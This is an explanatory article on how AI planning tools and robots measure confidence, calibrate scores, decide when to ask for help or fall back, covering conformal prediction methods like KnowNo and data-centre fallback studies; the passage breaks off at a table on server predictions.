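# Flagging uncertainty and failing safely in AI planning tools

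## What a confidence score means and when a tool should hold back

AI planning tools draft plans and estimates for people or machines to act on, such as the movements of a robot arm, a day's driving for a Mars rover, a change to a piece of software, or the budget of a building. Many now run on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some drafts are wrong, and a wrong plan tends to read as smoothly as a right one. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to give each output a score for how likely it is to be right, so that a person or the tool itself can hold back when the score is low.

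Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to new servers in a four-hour window on Saturday night. An AI tool drafts the plan and labels it "90% confidence". This means that of all the plans the tool labels 90%, nine in ten should succeed. The result of one move can't show whether the score was accurate, because 90% is compatible with both success and failure. To check the score, someone has to decide what counts as success (finishing within four hours? losing no records?) and which plans to include. A 90% score that is accurate across all the tool's plans may be badly off for database moves.

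### Ambiguous requests and missing knowledge

Statisticians distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself. For example, if the company keeps two customer databases, a live one and a copy for its analysts, and the request was just "move the customer database", technical knowledge can't determine which one the manager meant. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data or computation could reduce. Even if the request is clear, the tool may have to guess the copying speed because it has no data on the new type of server.

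In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match each kind of uncertainty with a response. The tool should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and look up the answer or hand the case over when a fact is missing. The manager can say which database to copy in five seconds but probably doesn't know the copying speed, so asking about speed wastes the manager's time and leaves the plan just as uncertain. A trial copy of a few gigabytes would help. If no trial is possible, the tool should not promise four hours. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) offers engineers a rough test: if a model's accuracy is still rising as its training data grows, more data will reduce the errors.

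Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that uncertainty about what task the user has in mind is neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic. It looks like noise from the model's side, but one reply from the user removes it. There is some disagreement about the remedy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, pair ambiguity with abstention (declining to answer), which seems right mainly when nobody is there to ask. A confidence score of 60% looks the same whether the request was vague or the data were thin, so a tool that has only the score cannot choose between asking the user and searching for more information.

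### Calibration, and a score that is calibrated but useless

A tool's scores are calibrated if 60% of the plans with a score of 60% work, 90% of the plans with a score of 90% work, and so on at every level. To see how people measure this, suppose the tool has drafted 100 plans and the company knows whether each one worked. Fifty plans had a score of 90%, and 40 of them worked. The other fifty had a score of 60%, and 20 of them worked.

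The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of outputs with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 10 and 20 points, and each group has half the outputs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The success rate was below the stated confidence in both groups, so the tool's overconfidence, which is its mean stated confidence minus its overall success rate, is also 15 points (75% − 60%).

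The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A plan rated at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it works and 0.81 if it fails. Over the 100 plans, the sum is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.36 = 22.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.225.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well the score separates good plans from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen plan that worked has a higher score than a randomly chosen plan that failed, with a tie counting as half. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The working plan has the higher score in 1,200 of them and the lower score in 200, and the other 1,000 are ties, so AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Taking ten points off every score would leave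 AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A tool that printed 60% beside every plan would have an ECE of exactly zero, since 60 of the 100 plans worked. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would give no hint as to which 40 plans will fail. This shows up in its AUROC, which is 0.5 (chance level), and in its Brier score, which rises to 0.24. Lin and colleagues explain the rise with a decomposition that goes back to Murphy (1973). The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the tool separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the first tool, that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. For the constant tool, the first two terms are zero, which leaves 0.24.

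AUROC can also mislead. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) describes two repair tasks from the Django software project, each of which a coding agent attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs but only 0.50 within either task. It separates the hard task from the easy one but can't help someone decide whether to stop a particular attempt. An AUROC figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which outputs were ranked against each other.

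Buyers of planning tools will mostly have to produce these calibration figures themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, although each included dozens of benchmark results. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. Still, measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each output, which most benchmarks already supply.

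### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for a probability along with its answer. This can work well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models, kept 99 after checking the reference answers, and measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence stated with the answer. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are rough. The stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues held the answers fixed and rephrased the request, the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A tool that acts above that threshold would have changed its decision on those answers.

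A model already computes token probabilities as it generates text. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. This score depends heavily on the text before the answer, even though it looks more objective than a stated percentage. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and measured each answer's token score after different prompts. The score's average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for the confidence the models stated in words. The tester's choice of prompt can therefore determine whether token scores or stated confidence looks better.

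Another approach is to sample the model several times and count how often the answers agree. But two answers can mean the same thing and differ in every word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers that imply each other and computed the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups. In a simplified version that uses only counts, ten samples that all mean the same give an entropy of 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over the raw wording. It catches errors that change from sample to sample but misses those the model makes every time. Such repeated errors are common enough to matter. In the trivia test, three further samples all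 agreed with the original answer on four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Plans are harder to compare, as Lin and colleagues point out, because two different database queries can return the same result, and the same call to an outside service can return different results on different days. "The same plan" therefore needs a definition that fits the task.

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models that all receive the same input, and the spread of their predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty. The method works fairly well in practice because models that agree on familiar inputs will often disagree on strange ones. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that training several models is expensive and that all of them may give the same wrong answer on some inputs. Nobody can check in advance which inputs those are.

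Distance from the training data is a different sort of signal because it concerns the input, not the output. A novelty detector compares a new case with the cases the model learned from and raises an alarm when the difference is large. According to the National Academies report, such a detector can miss new kinds of objects because deep networks learn to represent only the features that their training required. An object that differs in some other feature is represented much like the familiar ones. If every server in the training records had the same sort of disk, a model might never have learned to represent disks, and a server with an unusual disk would look ordinary. Even a correct alarm does not give the probability that the output is wrong, since an odd request can have an easy answer.

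Finally, probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its output will be right. They take very little compute to run, but most commercial services don't give the access to activations that they need. The evidence on them is mixed. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes predicted the failure of small agents in a crafting game with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after a single round. In a simulated web shop, another probe started at 0.591 and reached 0.896 by the third round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same coding task and found that early signals from probes and other monitors were consistently weak, with early monitors scoring between 0.50 and 0.55. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the benchmarks and models differ, but part of the gap may well be due to the Django effect. *Effectiveness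 of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives a similar warning about calibration. Its probe remained calibrated on new problems, but the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem also predicted the outcome, so a probe could do well by picking up only those features.

### Recalibration

When a score ranks plans properly but its values are too high or too low, Platt scaling is a simple way to correct them. It takes a set of past outputs with known results and fits a curve from the raw score s to a corrected probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), choosing a and b so that the corrected probabilities best match the results. In the example with 100 plans, a is about 5.97 and b about −3.99. The curve turns 90% into 80% and 60% into 40%, which are the rates the company observed, and a new plan with a raw score of 75% comes out at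 62%. On those 100 plans, the ECE falls from 0.15 to zero and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. Recalibration cannot fix a score that fails to separate good plans from bad, because the curve always rises and so keeps the plans in the same order. In the example, AUROC stays at 0.71.

The correction also works only while new cases resemble the old ones. According to the National Academies, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must match what the system will handle in use as closely as possible. Two recent papers show how much calibration can vary between settings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a score based on the majority answer among several samples had an ECE of about 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training aimed at calibration roughly halved the error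 on familiar questions and reduced it to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a multiple-choice exam in African languages and found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two measures were about equally good. A correction fitted to the English answers would not have accounted for the extra error in the African languages.

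### The threshold for acting

Even an honest 90% does not settle whether to go ahead, because that depends on what a mistake costs. Say that a review of the plan by an engineer costs c, that carrying out a bad plan costs L, and that the review always catches a bad plan. If the plan works with probability p, going ahead without a review has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. The review costs c whatever happens. The tool should therefore act alone only when

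(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

For the database move, suppose the review costs $200 and a failed night costs $5,000. Then c/L is 0.04 and the threshold is 96%. The plan's confidence score is 90%, so it goes to the engineer, because acting on it would risk an expected loss of $500 to save $200. The threshold is lower when failure costs less, and would be 50% if a failure cost only $400.

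This is the rejection rule from Chow's 1970 pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, applied to planning. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the general form, in which a classifier gives its best answer when the expected loss is below the loss from rejecting, rejects when it is above, and does either when they are equal. The rule also explains why language models tend to guess confidently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks award zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". That sets c equal to L, so the threshold drops to zero and guessing is never worse than abstaining. Developers who train towards such scores reward confident guessing.

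The rule depends on p being the true success rate. Suppose the tool reports 96% or slightly more on each of 100 plans, and the company lets them all through. At that rate about four will fail, at a cost of 20,000 dollars, which is what 100 reviews would have cost. If the true success rate is 80%, about twenty will fail, at a cost of 100,000 dollars, or 1,000 per plan, when a review would have cost 200. The company applied the rule correctly, but to a wrong estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* treats this problem formally and finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for separate classes of case can do better. For the company, this could mean a stricter threshold for database moves than for routine updates, if past results show that the tool's scores for database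 moves are too high.

High stakes raise the threshold, which makes it harder to check whether a tool meets it. With L at 50,000 dollars, the threshold is 99.6%. A tool whose plans succeed 99.6% of the time has a 67% chance of getting through 100 plans without a failure. A tool at 98% still has a 13% chance of doing the same, even though each of its unreviewed plans carries an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. A hundred successes in a row are therefore weak evidence that a tool meets the threshold.

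The threshold also depends on the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. Lin and colleagues describe an extension, learning to defer, in which the tool hands a case over only when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the engineer overlooks half of the bad plans, a review prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold in the example drops from 96% to 92%. The tool should therefore send fewer plans to a reviewer who is tired and missing errors, though finding a second reviewer would be better.

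### What to do instead of acting

The calculation so far allows only one alternative to acting, a review at a fixed price, but real tools have several. A tool's fail-safe default is what it does without further instruction when its confidence in its output is too low. It can stop, ask for guidance, switch to a simpler method, or combine these.

The classic example of stopping is a spacecraft's safe mode. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, a notice from the NASA laboratory that manages the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, describes safe mode as the precaution the craft is programmed to take when a condition has no more specific response. At the time of the notice, the orbiter had entered safe mode five times since its launch in 2005. Stopping works there because a probe already orbiting Mars loses little by waiting for engineers on Earth to work out what happened.

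Asking suits ambiguity, as with the two databases, but only if someone has the answer and will give it in time. Another option is to fall back on a simpler method, such as last year's migration script, which is slower but behaves in known ways. A fallback is only worth having if it works in the conditions that made the AI's plan doubtful, and a script that assumes the old servers might not. Combining responses is often best. In an example from the National Academies report, a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which is more cautious and also gives it a better look, and at night it could turn up its headlights. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, find a similar range of responses among language-model agents, from simply abstaining, to working out the cause of the uncertainty, to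 asking questions the agent has learned to choose for what the answers will reveal. They describe fixed thresholds as simple but brittle, and they note that abstaining makes an agent safer but less useful.

How much harm stopping does depends on when it happens. If the company calls off the database move before it begins, it loses a weekend. At two in the morning, with half the records on the new servers and customers' orders going to the old ones, halting may do more damage than either finishing a doubtful plan or rolling everything back. The probability of failure could be the same at both moments. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that risk alone cannot determine when to intervene. They use a quantity called intervention advantage, which is the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of letting the system carry on. Opening the wrong file and sending an email to the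 wrong person may be equally likely mistakes, but only the first is easy to undo. Pausing before sending the email is therefore worth far more than pausing before opening the file, and also far more than pausing after the email is sent.

The engineers who devised safe mode made this exception themselves. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) says the automatic system's main purpose is to put the craft into a safe state in which it can still take commands, "except during critical event periods". *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines those events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, and adds that they matter most when they commit the craft to something irreversible. For example, a probe that shuts down halfway through the engine burn meant to bring it into orbit will fly past the planet.

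## Robots that ask for help when several actions look right

A robot would save its owner little work if it asked for help before every action, but it will sometimes make mistakes if it never asks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) proposes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. In the paper's example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and only the plastic one is safe to heat.

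KnowNo first gives a language model a written description of the scene, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model the list as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Scoring a single letter avoids the bias against long answers. The four actions are supposed to differ in meaning, because rewordings of one action would split its probability between them.

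Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to the other three options together. The robot could take the most likely action or ask for help. Whether 0.30 for the metal bowl is high enough to justify asking depends on how reliable the model's probabilities are, and language models are often overconfident. KnowNo uses past tasks to decide when the robot should ask, through a statistical method called conformal prediction.

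### Setting the cut-off

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs a calibration set, which here is a collection of tasks for which a person has marked the right action. For each calibration task i, take the probability p that the model gave to the right action and compute the score

s_i = 1 − p.

A high score means that the model gave little probability to the action that was in fact right. With N calibration tasks and an error target ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

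k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. On a new task, every action with a probability of at least 1 − q enters the prediction set. If exactly one action is in the set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 99 calibration tasks and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the cut-off is a probability of 0.25. Both bowls' probabilities exceed it, so the robot asks which one the person means. A better model would have given higher probabilities to the right actions in the calibration tasks. If that brought the 90th smallest score down to 0.60, the cut-off would rise to 0.40, and the robot would heat the plastic bowl without asking.

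### Why the guarantee holds, and what it leaves out

The new task's score is unknown because nobody has marked the right action yet. But if the task comes from the same source as the 99 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and in those cases it is no larger than q. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − q, so it is in the set. The rate at which sets contain the right action is called coverage, and here it is 90%.

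This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces larger sets and more questions, but the coverage stays the same. But the number of calibration tasks limits how strict the target can be. With 99 tasks and an error target of 0.5%, k is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the only safe set contains every option. The 99.6% threshold for the high-stakes database move would require at least 249 calibration tasks.

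The 90% coverage is an average over the calibration sets that someone might have collected. With any particular set of 99 tasks, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three points, and one set in a hundred would give less than about 82%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 tasks and tightened their internal error target until they had a 99% chance of meeting the stated one. For a stated error of 15%, the internal target was about 11%. Marking the right actions took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

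The coverage guarantee is also an average over tasks. If a robot's sets contain the right action for all of 900 tidying tasks and none of 100 microwave tasks, its coverage is still exactly 90%. The guarantee therefore does not mean that a particular bowl has a 90% chance of being the right one.

The line-up argument holds only if the new task comes from the same source as the calibration cases. In a kitchen full of unfamiliar utensils, the right action may often fall below the cut-off, and the method would not detect this. A variant discussed below with data centres relaxes this requirement somewhat by giving more weight to calibration cases close to the new one. Going from coverage to a finished task also requires assuming that the written description of the scene is correct, that the robot's arm can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly.

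### Plans of several steps

Allowing a 10% error at each of five steps could add up to a 50% failure rate for the whole plan. The steps of a plan also violate the same-source assumption, because what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by treating a whole task as one calibration case. The task's score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.8.

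The robot then applies the resulting cut-off at every step. The lowest probability clears the cut-off exactly when all of them do, so the 90% now applies to the whole plan, and the robot can build its sets one step at a time without seeing what comes later. The calibration sequences assume that every earlier step went right, which is harmless because the task already counts as a failure once the robot has made a mistake. The drawback is that the robot asks more questions, because the lowest probability tends to be lower in a longer plan, which lowers the cut-off for every step.

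Sometimes several actions are acceptable, as when the person wants a soda and either of two cans would do. The calibration then uses the acceptable action to which the model gave the highest probability. The guarantee holds only if the person also chooses that action.

### How often the robots succeeded and how often they asked

In the first tests, a simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were vague about names, numbers or positions ("a few blocks"). The target was 85% success, with 200 trials for each method and type of vagueness. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The most direct comparison is with Simple Set, a method that uses the model's probabilities without adjusting them and adds actions, most likely first, until their combined probability passes a chosen level. On the vaguest instructions, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than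 Simple Set to reach the same success rate.

Simpler prompting had mixed results. Asking the model to list the set of plausible actions itself did worst. Asking it to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some levels of success, but doesn't let the user choose the level. Counting the model's choices over 20 different prompts also did well, but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes, all 20 runs missed the right action, so the method gave that action a probability of zero.

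In the first test with physical robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. Over 50 trials, KnowNo planned correctly in 76%, against a target of 75%, and completed the task in 74%. A robot that never asked for help completed 38%. KnowNo asked at 58% of steps, while Simple Set, tuned to the same planning success, asked at 72%. The reduction in help requests looks smaller per task, because KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials. An owner would have to stay nearby for most tasks and might find it easier to sort the food themselves.

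With a target of 85%, the kitchen robot produced a correct plan in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%, compared with 81% for Simple Set. It completed only 76% of the tasks. Most of the 11-point gap between planning and completion came from problems with the arm and sensors, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When the team swapped in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that favoured the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled, planning success stayed at 87% and the help rate rose to 86%, as the theory predicts for a worse model.

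These tasks were short, with three or four objects in view. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous instruction and a clear version. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on four models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The robot mostly either never asked for help or always asked, whether the instruction was ambiguous or clear. None of the methods reached 20% on a measure of overlap between the prediction set and the set of objects a person might have meant. In most comparisons, prompting the model to say "certain" or "uncertain" covered the intended action more often than the conformal methods did.

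The models are old now, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. But if a score is about the same for clear and ambiguous requests, neither conformal prediction nor recalibration can make it useful for telling them apart.

### Fewer needless questions

A better score is therefore the main way to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) improves the score by having the model reason from worked examples before it answers. A person marks the valid actions for a few hundred training tasks, and the model explains in writing why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the explanations for the three most similar tasks and adds them to the prompt. The model then explains the new case and picks an option, and the conformal step follows as before. The stored explanations are less likely to justify a wrong answer because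 the model is given the valid actions before it writes them.

Liang and colleagues also argue that success and help rates can hide bad behaviour. A robot may ask when the request was clear, ask about the wrong things, or be certain when it shouldn't be. They measured these errors on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%. They also ran a version of their method without the conformal step, in which the model simply lists the actions it considers valid.

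| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked, out of the clear tasks | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overconfident or wrong, out of the cases where it was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set matched the valid actions exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

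KnowNo came within half a point of its target, yet it asked for help on about half of the clear requests, and more than a third of the cases where it was certain were overconfident or wrong. These results are compatible because the guarantee is an average over all tasks, including the many in which the robot asked for help. It doesn't apply separately to the minority in which the robot acted alone. Nobody is checking the robot in those cases, so a buyer should ask how it performed in them.

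The version with no guarantee also did best on nearly every measure. One likely reason is that the conformal version treats the options as mutually exclusive. If Coke and Sprite are both valid, they split the probability, and each looks doubtful. Liang and colleagues tried a conformal method that scores whole sets of options, but it produced very cautious sets, so for now a team that wants the guarantee seems to have to accept lower accuracy.

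CoFineLLM, which Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, describe, changes the model itself. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right action and ignores the prediction set. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for sets with more than one action in them:

penalty = [right action is in the set] × max(0, r − c),

where r is the probability of the strongest wrong action, c is the cut-off, and the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. (The program uses a smooth curve in place of the bracket, so that training can follow its slope.) With a cut-off of 0.25, a right action at 0.60 and a rival at 0.35, the penalty is 0.10, and training pushes the rival down. If the right action is at only 0.10, there is no penalty, and training concentrates on getting the answer right first. The program recomputes the cut-off at intervals as the model changes.

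The test used a model with one billion parameters in a small grid world, where it had to find, fetch and place objects using six basic actions. The coverage target was 95%. Before training, every set contained all six actions, so the agent asked for help at every step. Ordinary training reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps and CoFineLLM reduced it to 9.7%, both with coverage of 98.7%. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Ordinary training accounted for most of the reduction in questions, and CoFineLLM's extra penalty removed about a quarter of those that remained. The advantage was larger at a target of 85%, where the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%. At 96% the rate fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%, although strict targets are where people most need fewer questions.

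### Tasks unlike the calibration tasks

Two of these studies also tested what happens when the tasks change. Liang and colleagues tried 100 tasks with objects and instructions that were new to the system. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded in 80% of the tasks, against its target of 85%, and asked for help in 86%. With GPT-4, it succeeded in 85%. With a sample of 100 tasks, a true rate of 85% could easily produce a result anywhere from 78% to 92%, so neither result is strong evidence about whether the guarantee still held. With GPT-4, the direct version of introspective planning, which depends on finding similar examples, fell from 99.5% on familiar tasks to 92% on the new ones, but still did better than KnowNo.

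Wang and colleagues kept the cut-off from the original grid world and moved the agent to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 missions, coverage was 98.1% for CoFineLLM and 95.1% for the model with ordinary training, both above the 95% target. CoFineLLM asked for help at 6% of steps, about half as often as the other model. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The four types of mission were the same as before, and both models completed more missions without help than in the original world (58.9%, up from 41.2%, for the model with ordinary training). The new missions were probably easier, and a shift towards easier tasks does not threaten coverage, so a shift towards harder ones would have been a better test.

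Even when the kitchen stays the same, an average can hide poor results on a particular group of tasks. When Liang and colleagues tested only safety-critical tasks with GPT-4, KnowNo's success was 83%, close to its usual level, but 64% of its prediction sets included an unsafe action, compared with 7% on the mixed tasks. A robot in this position would ask for help, but the choices it offered might include an unsafe one, such as the metal bowl.

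### When no listed action is right

KnowNo's option E covers cases where the model hasn't proposed the right action. If E is the correct choice and is in the set, the person supplies the missing action. Option E doesn't help when the model proposes the right action but the robot lacks the skill to perform it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) criticise KnowNo in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* for assuming that the robot can always carry out the plan it has chosen.

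Their system starts from movements the robot can make. It draws ten sample movements from the robot's control program, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and has a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) describe the outcomes in words. These descriptions and "none of the above" become the options. If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot makes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to take over the controls, and it later trains on the correction. Asking a question in words would not help, because the robot still could not do what the answer required.

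A vision-language model often fails to choose "none of the above" when it should. In one example, a person asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sample movements put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to pick the right-hand hole, even though the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible intentions with their probabilities, judge the options under each intention, and add up the results. "None of the above" then gets a reasonable share of the probability, because the person may be left-handed. With this score, coverage reached the 85% target in simulation and on a physical arm. Asking for help raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, though this is only about three trials in 20. In a task that involved moving a cup, people had to step in for 6% of the robot's steps, compared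 with 10% when they watched and intervened as they saw fit. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because it counts each question and its answer together as a single step.

An escape option can also fail because of its position in the list of answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) gave six open vision-language models images of failed robot tasks and asked for the cause, with "cannot be determined" as one of the answers. Moving that answer from last to first reduced refusals from between 78% and 100% to between 0% and 6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way. This experiment did not use conformal prediction, but KnowNo's option E always comes last, and GPT-3.5 was biased towards it. A calibrated cut-off would preserve coverage as long as the order stayed the same, but some of the robot's questions would still result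 from the order of the options rather than from anything in the kitchen.

### When the person answers wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee depends on people choosing correctly whenever the right action is among the options. Suppose coverage is 90%, the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks, and people pick the wrong option 5% of the time. Success could then fall to about 87%, since 0.90 − 0.67 × 0.05 ≈ 0.87. This loss is modest but grows with the number of questions, and people who have to answer too many may well make more mistakes, a problem that also arises with driverless cars.

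Pathak and Krishna tested a robot that, after a failure, could act on its own diagnosis or ask a scripted human one question. The human named the true cause 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one added 10, and a question carried a penalty of 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. With a perfect human, the penalty for asking would always be 4, and the threshold would be 0.70. The robot should therefore ask a less reliable human less often, as with the tired engineer who reviews database plans.

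None of the six models behaved like this. Three of them asked every time, even when a question cost 10 units and the best policy was never to ask. Their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on the robot's measured accuracy and the costs, not on the model's own confidence. For the four models with enough data, the answer to one question raised the rate of correct diagnosis to between 70% and 81%. Unaided, they had done no better than always guessing the most common cause.

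Those figures depend on the human answering in the same words as the robot's list. With other wording, a correct answer can still lead to the wrong action. When the scripted replies sounded more like a person ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), one model's accuracy after a reply fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while two others held steady.

In some cases the robot did not need to ask a person. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier could identify the cause from the robot's force sensors 99% of the time, but the best image classifier managed only 55%. From images alone, none of the six vision-language models did better than guessing the most common cause. Four did when they were given ten lines of text summarising the force readings. They were still right only about half the time, so the readings would not have replaced the human, but checking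 them took far less effort than asking a person.

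## Data-centre planning: rejecting a prediction and falling back

A program that shares out processors in a data centre has to decide every second, and one that picks a storage drive for each read has a few millionths of a second. No person can answer questions that quickly, so most of these tools need a fallback that works without one. In *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure* (2026), Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues from MIT and Google added checks and fallbacks to three engineering tools, which design servers, manage a cluster of machines and route requests to storage drives. Because a prediction's error can't be known when the prediction is used, they compute an uncertainty for each prediction as a stand-in, and the tool falls back when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

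### Predictions for a server nobody has built

Server designers have to decide how much memory bandwidth a new machine needs, which is the number of gigabytes per second that can move between its memory and its processors. On one type of Google server, code-named Topaz, memory traffic stops rising once the processors are about 60% busy, a sign that the server has too little bandwidth. Detailed simulators can reveal such a shortage in advance but take hours to run. Gohil and colleagues trained faster models on 1.2 million samples from four types of server (Quartz, Jade, Topaz and Opal). Each model uses a server's specification and mix of jobs to predict the level that memory traffic stays below 90% of the time.

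Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on new data from the four server types in their training data. On Amber, a fifth type missing from that data, their errors were 56% to 94%. The neural network had an error of 7.0% on the known types but the largest error on Amber, so the usual test did not reveal how badly a model would do on a new type. This is a serious problem for a design tool, because all the servers it helps to design are new.

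The team then tried a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each internal weight rather than the single fixed value an ordinary network has. It draws new values from these ranges on every run, so repeated runs on the same input give different predictions. Their mean serves as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The predictions should be close together for inputs like the training data and spread out where the data put few constraints on the weights. In *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, an earlier letter on the same servers, Gohil, Dev and colleagues ran the network 100 times for each test. In practice, a designer can stop once another run changes the standard deviation by less than 5%, which takes under a minute.

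| Trained on | Tested on | Average error | Uncertainty (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | The same four | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | Amber | 47.7% | 15.6 |
| Quartz, Topaz | The same two | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
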